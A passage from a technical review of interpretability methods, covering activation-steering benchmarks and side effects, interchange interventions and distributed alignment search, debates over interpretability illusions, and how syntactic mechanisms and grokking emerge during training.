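AxBench does not measure whether steering a model towards yoga also makes it worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with something dangerous. Several benchmarks from 2026 test for such side effects. For example, SteeringSafety covers nine aspects of safety, and CLaS-Bench tests steering in 32 languages.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced the broadest benchmark, SteerScope, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They tested 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models, again with 500 concepts, and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They summarise side effects as the average decline on 11 measures, each scaled by its range.

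Some recent methods beat prompting on AxBench's score. One, A-PSR, is designed to imitate the effect of a prompt. It learns a direction for every layer and varies the steering strength from token to token. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 on a 0-to-2 scale, with an average side effect of 0.12. But in SteerScope, no activation steering method, including A-PSR, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects. This result depends on giving all 11 measures equal weight, and someone who cares mainly about the concept might still prefer A-PSR. Steering also has an adjustable strength, which prompting lacks.

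Yang and colleagues chose the steering strength in English, then also gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These results are for Gemma-2-2B. "Retention" is the improvement in AxBench's overall score in the other languages divided by the improvement in English.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Retention |
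|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

For most methods, the concept appeared about as often in the other languages, but the responses were less relevant to the instruction. A test that checked only for the concept would not have detected the drop in relevance.

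A method's ranking can depend heavily on the set-up. The trained steering vector scored 0.001 in AxBench on this same model and layer, but in SteerScope, which used new training data and a different range of steering strengths, it expressed concepts about as well as ReFT-r1. SAEs and linear probes did badly in both benchmarks, and in SteerScope each improved the overall score on this model by less than 0.1.

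*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. These side effects were largely predictable in advance. They were often asymmetric, so steering towards behaviour A could strengthen B even though steering towards B weakened A.

The side effects of steering can be small. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the most robust method steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty or compassion while keeping the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, within about 3 points of the original at every strength tried. The study used a much larger model than the Gemma models in SteerScope and steered only two traits, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the smaller side effects.

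### Steering as evidence about the model

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is an unfair baseline for interpretability methods because developers train models to follow prompts. This objection is weak if the aim is to control a model, since a user can just write the prompt, but it is better if the aim is to explain the model. Prompting scores highest on AxBench without any hypothesis about where the model represents a concept, so a high score is not enough to support such a hypothesis.

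Successful steering shows that an edit is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses the edited direction to produce that behaviour. In the hand-built adder from the first section, for example, the second hidden unit holds the sum of all three digits. Suppose a researcher believes it holds only x + y. Adding 6 to x + y should raise the output by 6, and adding 6 to this unit does that on every input, so the steering test gives a perfect score even though the researcher is wrong.

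Steering can't distinguish a unit that encodes x + y from one that encodes x + y + z, because raising either sum by 6 has the same effect on the answer. The interchange test exposes the mistake of treating the second as the first, because swapping a unit that encodes x + y + z also transfers z and so rarely gives the predicted answer.

Something similar may happen in language models. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAE edits and lens edits for the same topic pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, even when both succeeded. The model may represent a topic in several ways, or one of the edits may work by a route the model doesn't normally use, and the success rate is the same in either case.

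*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) tested steering and interchange at the same place in a model. Its method learns a subspace without an algorithm for the task or correct answers. The researcher lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them. For a multiple-choice question, the list is the question's answer letters. During training, the method uses the model's own answer for the source, even when it is wrong. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method located variables about as well as supervised training with the same amount of data.

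Because each possible answer has a known place in the subspace, the researcher can also request an answer without a source input. After training for both purposes, the edits produced 94.8% of the requested answers on held-out examples, more than swapping in activations from real prompts at the same site. A steering score can therefore overstate how much of the behaviour a site controls through the activations that real inputs produce. A similar concern applies to DAS, which outscored a full swap of activations in CausalGym.

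A failed steering attempt is also hard to interpret. A feature that responds to coffee in the input may help the model answer questions about coffee, even if turning it up never makes the model write the word. A direction can also change a model's outputs without controlling what its label suggests. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tried to steer models towards correct reasoning. The edits fixed some wrong answers but spoiled some right ones, with no reliable improvement. Applying them at more places changed more answers but mostly increased the number that got worse.

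*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes a more informative comparison using function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms. The researchers first patch in the model's own activation from a prompt with correct examples, to test whether this is enough to redirect the model at that layer. They then add the function vector at its usual strength, and test whether the same direction still works when the change is only as large as the natural difference between prompts with correct and shuffled examples. Finally, they try other directions of the same length, including a random one and the vector for a different task. If the random direction worked nearly as well, the effect would come from the size of the change rather than what the vector represents.

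## High scores in networks that lack the mechanism

Researchers can also run a control by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. A network with random weights has learned no algorithm, so if a method still finds one, the algorithm must have come from the method.

### Boundless DAS in an untrained model

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tried this with Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that learns how many directions to swap as well as which ones. They mainly studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that follows instructions. They told it to say yes if an amount lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. In the hypothesised algorithm, the model checks the amount against each limit and says yes if it passes both checks.

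Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 86% at the best location. IIA reached only 70% and 72% for two rival algorithms, one of them based on the distance from the midpoint between the limits. At one good location, replacing the trained rotation with a random one lowered IIA from 83% to 53%.

In an untrained model of the same size, which got almost no prompts right, Boundless DAS scored between 0% and 69%, depending on the token. Always giving the more common answer would score 66%, only slightly below the top result. The swaps pushed the model towards "yes" and "no" but did not make it choose correctly between them. Boundless DAS could also push the model towards "dog" and "give", the words in CausalGym's control task.

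The untrained model's IIA fell to 0% on every robustness check, and also when the researchers applied the trained swap to a second untrained model with different random weights. In Alpaca, by contrast, a rotation trained on one price range scored 95% on another, and still scored 83% when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". Boundless DAS had therefore gained some control over which words the untrained model produced, but had not made it follow the algorithm. Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to chance and suspect that very large models are more prone to it. The rotation for a model of this size has 16.8 million trainable numbers, which gives it many ways to fit the data by chance.

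### Why some map always fits

Boundless DAS can only rotate activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, a perfect match is always possible. Their theorem concerns alignment maps, which are featurizers with an exact inverse. It states that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map gives an IIA of 100%. The assumptions are:

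- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would make the network produce it.
- The network is large enough for its layers and neurons to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

These are all fairly easy to satisfy. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

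The addition algorithm from the first section shows how a map can exploit these assumptions. The algorithm computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. Suppose a network adds correctly but uses a different method. Because every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can determine the input from its activation and rewrite that activation as two numbers, S and a code for the whole input. The activation for the base input (1, 2, 3) becomes (3, 123), and the activation for the source input (4, 5, 6) becomes (9, 456).

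Swapping the first number gives (9, 123). No real input produces this pair, because 1 + 2 is not 9, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation, including one that makes the network output 12, the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, and the first ensures that real inputs leave many activations unused. The fifth assumption is needed because if the source has the same sum as the base, the swap changes nothing and the network must already give the right answer.

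The map does the addition here, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an answer. Sutter and colleagues describe their result as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not prove that anyone could find such a map by training, or that a trained map would work on new inputs.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map to see how much training could achieve. The first selects single neurons, the second rotates the activation as DAS does, and the third is a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

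In their first task, hierarchical equality, a small network receives four short vectors and has to output whether the first pair and the last pair are both equal or both unequal. The hypothesised algorithm tests each pair for equality, then checks whether the two answers agree. In an untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on held-out examples. This was the best of five runs training the map on the first layer, and there are only two possible answers, but the score is still far above what an untrained network should allow.

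A different algorithm for the same task, which starts by copying the first vector, scored about 50% with every kind of map, even in networks that had learned the task. If its assumptions hold, the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist for this algorithm too. Further experiments suggested that none was found because the maps tested were too small.

The second task was indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The variable records which of the two names the sentence repeats. With a nonlinear map at the middle layer, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. Only the two largest models learn the task with training. Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, so these experiments show that the problem extends beyond what the theorem proves.

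The perfect scores depended on the names, however. When the training and test sentences used different names, the maps failed. A likely reason is that each map had learned how to make its model produce particular names, which would be of no use for names it had never seen. (In the 410M model, simpler maps became sufficient as the model's training went on.)

### What linear maps rule out and what they assume

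A rotation applies the same formula to every activation, so it can't look up a separate answer for (9, 123). After a swap, every number in the new activation is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the base and source activations. The network's later layers have to do the rest of the computation.

The hand-built adder from the first section shows this protection. Its hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and its output copies x + y + z. No rotation produces the algorithm's answer for S on every pair of inputs, however many directions it swaps.

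But this protection comes from the map being a rotation, and not all other linear maps provide it. Suppose a map uses the first unit's value as its first coordinate and the second unit's value minus the first's as its second. For the base (1, 2, 3), the units are 3 and 6, so the coordinates are 3 and 3. Swapping in the source's first coordinate, 9, gives 9 and 3, and the inverse map sets the second unit to 9 + 3 = 12. The output ignores the first unit, from which the map took S, but the swap works on every pair because the map connects that unit to the second, which the output uses.

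Restricting maps to rotations also assumes that the network represents each variable along a set of directions (the linear representation hypothesis). Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are not represented this way. Rotations can miss these concepts, while complex enough maps can find concepts that the model doesn't have. They call this a dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

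### A direction that creates its own pathway

Even a single direction can give a perfect score for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third.

The first unit is causally disconnected, meaning that it does not affect the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if its value changed, but its value is the same on every input. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

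With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third unit, also gives the correct output. The source and base activations differ by (4, 0, 4), so this swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation, making it (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

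The same calculation works for any two inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100%. Swapping the first or second unit alone would not change the output. The combined direction works because the first unit's value differs between the inputs and the second unit carries that difference to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They trained DAS directions to transfer the order of the two names in indirect object sentences. One direction was in the hidden neurons of an MLP block that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the other was in the residual stream just after that block. The block has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the rest of the model.

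| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

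The preference is the logit difference between the two names, and a fall of more than 100% means that the model tends to prefer the wrong one. (No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so the last row leaves out the part that three important attention heads ignore.)

Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect of the direction in the MLP block, but almost none of the effect of the direction in the residual stream. Swapping the whole MLP block slightly favours the correct name. The residual-stream direction also outscores a full swap, as DAS did in CausalGym, so outscoring a full swap is not enough to show that a direction is spurious.

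When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP block's weights with random ones, they still found a direction in the block, with an even stronger effect than before. The direction's existence therefore can't depend on anything the block had learned. They argue that such directions should be common, because any MLP block between two communicating components receives the information they exchange and can write to the direction they use.

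This may also explain why facts in a language model can be edited in MLP blocks that don't seem to store them. Hase and colleagues found this in 2023 with ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to the weights of one block. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits with an intervention along one direction, and that intervention stopped working when they removed the direction's disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where the model stored the original fact.

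### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information.

They first argue that the test for illusions would also reject the correct answer. In the copying network, the third unit's direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Using only the second part when swapping from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the one unit that really carries x as an illusion.

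But the calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, and a swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1. The rescaled swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, not the larger discrepancy that Wu and colleagues expect. The third unit therefore passes the test, but so does the spurious direction, because the output depends on only one direction and removing the disconnected part always leaves that one. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test works. The GPT-2 results are better evidence because the test does separate the two directions there. Wu and colleagues are still right that a faithful direction can have a disconnected part, so finding such a part is not enough to reject a direction.

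Their second objection is that the measure can exaggerate small changes. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the other 0.495, a shift to 0.5025 and 0.4975 counts as a fall of about 50%, although the model's behaviour hardly changes. They prefer IIA and interpret a score of about 4% as a failure to find anything. The warning is fair, but GPT-2's initial preference was much stronger, at about 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7% on this measure would reduce that to roughly 6 to 1, which is substantial for one component even though it rarely flips the answer.

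They also criticise a related experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction could succeed just by making the model return the source's answer. This is a serious weakness of that experiment, but the directions for name order worked on held-out names, objects and sentence templates.

Both groups agree that the order of the names is in the residual stream after this layer, where the reply reports an IIA of 70%, but they disagree about how to describe the MLP block. The copying network also fits the description x − x + x, in which two pathways normally cancel and the spurious direction changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible and that there is no agreed definition of the true explanation, but they think it unlikely that nearly every MLP block between two communicating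 components contains strong pathways that happen to cancel. The result with random weights supports them, because it would be strange to credit a block with a mechanism that any random block also has.

### More than one perfect explanation

The third unit and the spurious direction both score 100% in the copying network, so IIA can't choose between them. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, identify four ways in which an explanation can fail to be unique:

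- Several circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour without error.
- One circuit can have several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms can match one network with an IIA of 100%.
- One algorithm can match several subspaces of a network with an IIA of 100%.

Some of these high scores are harmless. In Alpaca, an algorithm with a variable for only the lower price limit scored 90%, slightly more than the one with variables for both limits. The two are compatible, because the first checks the upper limit within a later step. High scores matter more when two algorithms behave identically on the tested inputs but differ elsewhere, because even a perfect IIA then gives no reason to expect one behaviour rather than the other on new inputs.

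### Activations that no input produces

In the copying network, checking for activations that no real input produces does not distinguish the spurious swap from the correct one. Every real input gives an activation of the form (x, 0, x), but the spurious swap gave (3, 2, 1) and the correct swap gave (1, 0, 5), neither of which has that form.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural distribution. The paper distinguishes harmless from pernicious cases by how the rest of the network responds. In the copying network, (1, 0, 5) is harmless because the output uses the third unit as it always does. The other activation is pernicious because it makes the second unit active, which never happens on real inputs.

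The harmless activation is farther from the nearest natural one (2.8) than the pernicious activation is (2.4), so distance alone doesn't separate the two cases. The 2026 study of function vectors in the previous section limited an edit to the size of natural differences between prompts. That limit rules out effects due only to the edit's size, but it would allow the spurious swap here, which moves the activation by 2.8 when the natural difference between the two inputs is 5.7.

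A better check is to examine the directions that later components use. Makelov and colleagues measured how much the MLP block contributed to the direction that later attention heads use to determine which name to attend to. This contribution barely depended on the order of the names before the swap, but depended on it strongly afterwards, with the opposite sign. The check requires knowing which later components matter, and researchers rarely know this for a new task.

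Another approach is to prevent the divergence. The 2025 paper adds a modified loss for the subspaces that carry the causal variables. This improved interventions on inputs outside the training distribution, though so far the evidence comes from synthetic tasks.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

One remedy is to limit the map or where researchers apply it. Rotations can't perform the lookup in the theorem, but they can miss nonlinear variables and can still activate dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because earlier components can't bypass it at that token. CausalGym and RAVEL already do this, which makes them less vulnerable to the problem found in MLP blocks. For nonlinear maps, researchers could report accuracy alongside complexity, but Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers tried this with probes and never agreed on how to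 balance the two.

Held-out inputs expose memorisation only if they differ from the training inputs in the right way. The nonlinear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names. In the price task, changing the range or the answer words exposed the chance result in the untrained model. Even a strict split can miss a dormant pathway, because such a pathway can generalise. The spurious direction in GPT-2, for example, worked on new names and templates.

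Untrained networks show how much a method can achieve without a learned mechanism. If a method scores 100% on an untrained network, a score of 100% on the trained network is uninformative. A low score on the untrained network is only partly reassuring, because training creates many features that a map could exploit even if the model doesn't use them for the task. Randomising one component inside a trained model, as Makelov and colleagues did, is a more precise test of whether that component's weights matter, but it provides little evidence about a variable that depends on many components.

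The last remedy is to claim no more than the evidence supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case. The paper illustrates the hierarchy with a model that refuses harmful requests.

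| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new attacks |
| A certain change would have made the model refuse one request that it answered | The change would have worked in that case | The change will work on other requests |

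By this standard, the result for the spurious direction in the copying network is correct as a claim about an intervention but not about the network's own mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. To choose between the explanations, a researcher still has to find an intervention on which they differ. In the copying network, one could hold the second unit at 0 during both swaps. Swapping the third unit would still give 5, while the spurious swap would leave the output at 1. But this test assumes that the three units are the right parts to hold fixed, which someone who describes the network as x − x + x would dispute.

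## How two grammatical mechanisms form during the training of Pythia-1B

Most of the experiments so far study a model after training has finished. Researchers can also run the same interventions on checkpoints, copies of the model's weights saved during training, to see when each location in the model starts to affect its behaviour. Arora and colleagues did this for two CausalGym tasks in Pythia-1B and concluded that the model learns both mechanisms "in discrete stages, not gradually". Their results are fairly good evidence about which locations the model uses first, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether each change was sudden.

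### The two tasks

The first task uses a negative polarity item, a word such as "any" that normally needs a negation, a question or a similar context:

- No athlete that loved the ministers has landed ⇒ any
- The athlete that loved the ministers has landed ⇒ some

Only the first word differs. The model predicts the next word from its activation at the last token, so information about "No" has to reach "landed" across a clause that is irrelevant to the choice.

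The second task is a filler-gap dependency in which the gap comes after a distant preposition:

- My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of ⇒ full stop
- My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of ⇒ him

In the first sentence, "who" already stands for the helper, so "of" can't have another object. The second sentence has no filler, so "of" still needs an object. The fully trained Pythia-1B assigns a higher probability to the right word than the wrong one on 97% of the polarity examples and 89% of the filler-gap examples.

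### How to read the maps

Arora and colleagues trained DAS from scratch at each checkpoint and plotted its log odds-ratio for every layer and sentence region in a grid, where darker cells mean larger effects.

A swap at an earlier word can change the answer only if a later layer reads from that position. Suppose the model copies the information about "No" to "has" in layer 5 and never uses the original again. Swapping at "No" would then work after any of layers 1 to 4 but not after layer 5 or later, while swapping at "has" would start to work after layer 5. The layer where the effect moves from one word to another is therefore roughly the layer where the information moved.

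In the fully trained model, the negation information moves from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later layers, where the model uses it to predict "any". The filler-gap map is similarly complex, with effects at "who", the following "the", the main verb "forged" and the final "of".

These maps show that later layers use the information at each of these words, but they don't prove that it all travels along a single chain. A copy could also go straight from "No" to "landed". One could test this by swapping at "No" in an early layer while holding "has" at its original value. If that cut the score from 4 to 1, most of the effect would pass through "has". If the score barely changed, there would be another route.

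### When each location starts to matter

The table shows when Arora and colleagues report each change.

| Training step | Polarity item | Filler-gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Effects at "No" (in all layers but the last) and at "landed" | – |
| 2,000 | "has" joins in the middle layers, and the effect at "No" retreats to the early layers | Effects at "who", the following "the" and the final "of" |
| 3,000 | "that" joins | – |
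| After 10,000 | – | "forged" joins |

(They call the first location "the NPI", but "any" is the word the model has to predict and isn't in the input. They almost certainly mean the opening "No" or "The", since they describe the early mechanism as moving information directly from the word that differs to the output position.)

At step 1,000, the information about "No" stays at that word until very late in the network, then moves directly to "landed". Later in training, it passes through words in between, which lets it leave "No" in much earlier layers. Arora and colleagues describe the filler-gap mechanism in the same way, although its map at step 2,000 already shows an effect at "the", between the filler and the output.

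Both mechanisms form early in Pythia-1B's 143,000 training steps. The polarity mechanism has all its stops after about 2% of training, and the filler-gap mechanism gets its last stop some time after 7%.

### Scores at checkpoints where the model can't do the task

A map is evidence about how a model does a task only if the model could do the task at that checkpoint. Arora and colleagues print the task accuracy above each polarity map. Readers need it because DAS can score well even when the model can't do the task, as it did on an "ever"/"never" task in Pythia-14M. Fully trained models' scores on these two tasks show the same problem.

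| Task | Model | Accuracy | Full swap | Probe | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity item | 14M | 56% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 5.62 |
| Polarity item | 160M | 86% | 2.74 | 2.57 | 8.09 |
| Polarity item | 1B | 97% | 4.41 | 4.33 | 10.51 |
| Filler-gap | 14M | 49% | 0.12 | 0.17 | 2.15 |
| Filler-gap | 160M | 77% | 3.20 | 3.23 | 7.70 |
| Filler-gap | 1B | 89% | 6.22 | 6.23 | 11.82 |

Pythia-14M is barely better than guessing on the polarity task. Its DAS score is still more than half of Pythia-1B's, while its full-swap score is less than a sixth. A small, fully trained model differs from a large, partly trained one, but DAS could be misleading in the same way at an early checkpoint. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had an effect in Pythia-1B even at step 0, before training.

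The maps therefore can't show how strong a mechanism was at each checkpoint. In this table, the full swap and the probe follow accuracy much more closely than DAS does, so they would be better measures of a mechanism's growth.

### What the probes confirm

The published maps show DAS scores without subtracting the control-task score. In the finished model, the subtraction lowers the DAS score from 10.51 to 3.32 on the polarity task and from 11.82 to 3.51 on the filler-gap task. The code that Arora and colleagues released can train every method on the "dog" and "give" labels, so corrected maps look feasible. They would be most useful at steps 0 and 1,000, where it is hardest to distinguish a mechanism that is starting to form from one that DAS has created.

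The better evidence so far comes from maps that Arora and colleagues also made with linear probes, which don't train on the model's output. DAS gave larger effects throughout, but both methods found the strongest effects in each layer in largely the same regions. This makes it unlikely that the stops at "that", "has" and "forged" are artifacts of DAS, and it supports the rough order in which they appear.

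The agreement between the two methods has limits because both swap a single direction and learn it from the same sentences. If the model already stored the negation at "that" before step 3,000 but spread it over several directions, both methods could miss it. A full swap at each checkpoint would test this. In the finished model, full swaps and probes score almost the same on both tasks, so one direction seems to be enough by then.

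### Were the changes sudden?

*Pythia*, an overview of the released models, lists checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two up to step 512, and every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onward. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

The maps can't show whether "has" becomes important "abruptly", as Arora and colleagues write, or gradually between checkpoints. Suppose the score at "has" is 0 at step 1,000 and 4 at step 2,000. It may have risen by 0.4 every hundred steps, or stayed at 0 until step 1,600 and then jumped. The two maps would be the same in either case. This limitation matters most for the polarity task, where every reported change falls between neighbouring checkpoints.

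Refitting the direction at each checkpoint is sensible because the model may change how it encodes negation during training, and an old direction could then fail even though the information was still there. But refitting adds another uncertainty, since a new location could appear in the results because the feature became easier for DAS to find in its 100 training steps. It also doesn't show whether the model extended its early mechanism or replaced it. Testing the direction from step 2,000 on the model at step 1,000, and the reverse, would help, although a failure could just mean that the encoding had changed.

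The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that the mechanism changed its layout during training. The effect appeared later at some locations than at others, and the effect at "No" became limited to earlier layers as the effect at "has" replaced it in later ones. If training had only strengthened one fixed mechanism, the effect would have grown at all the locations together. It is still unknown whether the layout changed in jumps. Pythia's developers released the exact order of the training data, so researchers could test this by training the model again over this stretch and saving it every 50 steps.

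### Repeating the test with other methods and models

The closest replication is *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, in which Kumon and Yanaka studied filler-gap sentences in Pythia-1B at training steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 143,000. They swapped whole activations, which requires no training, so their method avoids the problem that DAS can create an effect through its own training.

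They compared a common construction, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked", with pseudo-clefts such as "Who the dancer is listening to", which are about 15 times rarer in a corpus of English. Scores for both rose at every checkpoint, faster in the early layers than in the later ones. The common construction had roughly reached its final scores by step 4,000, but the pseudo-cleft had not by step 10,000. This fits the idea that the model learns common constructions first. They found the same pattern in the other constructions they tested.

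A steady rise over six checkpoints doesn't rule out sudden changes, because a score that jumps between two checkpoints also only goes up. The study also doesn't directly test the later stop at "forged", since the verb is the last word in the common construction. But it does show that the finished model relies heavily on three attention heads in the middle layers to get the information to a verb. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the output of these heads by up to 1.5, the model generally became better at preferring grammatical filler-gap sentences in an existing benchmark, or stayed about as good where it had little room to improve. It also improved on subject-verb agreement across distractors, so the heads may track sentence structure more generally.

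The results for polarity items were less uniform. The finished model handles "No", "if" and superlatives in noticeably different ways, and it moves information about "No" particularly early. CausalGym therefore describes how Pythia-1B learned to connect "No" with "any", but its account may not hold for the other contexts that allow "any".

Kumon and Yanaka also found that DAS directions did badly on sentences with new words and a new template, while swapping whole activations gave similar results with or without these changes. CausalGym's training and test sentences share templates and vocabulary, so it did not test its DAS maps this way at any checkpoint.

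In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) refitted DAS at 19 checkpoints of a much smaller model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 Small and was trained on text that imitates the language a child encounters up to about age 12. For questions such as "What did the doctor do?", the best score was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens and around 3 after 10 million, passed 8 at around 50 million, and reached 10.6 after 100 million. These scores again lack a control task, so DAS's flexibility may have contributed to the early ones, though the low starting score shows that DAS doesn't always find a large effect in a barely trained model.

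Directions trained on one construction also worked on another, as Boguraev and colleagues found in Pythia. After 100 million tokens, directions trained on sentences such as "Actually, the book the author read" scored 7.8 on questions, and directions trained on questions scored 6.2 on those sentences. This is some evidence that DAS did not merely learn to produce one token, because questions call for a question mark and the other sentences don't.

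Desai and Nair repeated each experiment with at least six random seeds, but always on checkpoints from the same training run. The seeds show how much the measurements vary, but not whether another model would learn in the same order. The PolyPythias models, which repeat the training of smaller Pythia models with different seeds, would allow that test.

Their checkpoints are much closer together than Pythia's, at least in tokens. Their whole range, from 1 to 100 million tokens, equals about 48 steps of Pythia's training. The comparison is loose because Pythia updates its weights only once every 2.1 million tokens, but it shows how much a model might learn between two of Pythia's later checkpoints. The smooth curve doesn't prove that learning was gradual. Each point averages over many sentences, so sudden changes at different times for different words would blur together. The curve also uses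 only the best-scoring layer, which hides any movement between layers.

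## Other training histories as evidence about explanations

An explanation of how a trained model does a task also implies something about how it behaved earlier in training. If Pythia-1B chooses between "any" and "some" by moving information about "No" through particular words, it should have chosen badly before that pathway, or some earlier version of it, existed. Researchers can test such predictions on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The maps of Pythia-1B were hard to interpret because DAS can create effects itself and because the checkpoints were far apart. Other studies of training avoid some of these problems, and one intervenes on the training process as well as the network.

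### Modular addition: a mechanism that forms before test accuracy rises

The clearest training history comes from a network small enough to explain almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so the answer returns to 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

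The finished network adds by rotation. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the values for a and b into those for a + b, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Each possible answer c gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. A single frequency may barely separate neighbouring answers; with k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five "key" frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

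A weighted sum of these five waves explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real output with this sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

Researchers can use this explanation to compute two measures at any checkpoint. The restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the key frequencies, so it falls as the rotation mechanism improves. The excluded loss is the loss after removing the key frequencies. On the training pairs, it rises as the network comes to rely on rotation instead of memorised answers.

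The restricted loss can detect a mechanism that doesn't show in the network's answers. Suppose that on a test pair, rotation gives the right answer a score of 5 and a wrong one a score of 2, but the memorising part of the network adds 8 to the wrong one. The wrong answer then wins by 10 to 5. Keeping only the key frequencies removes the added 8, so the right answer scores higher, at 5 to 2.

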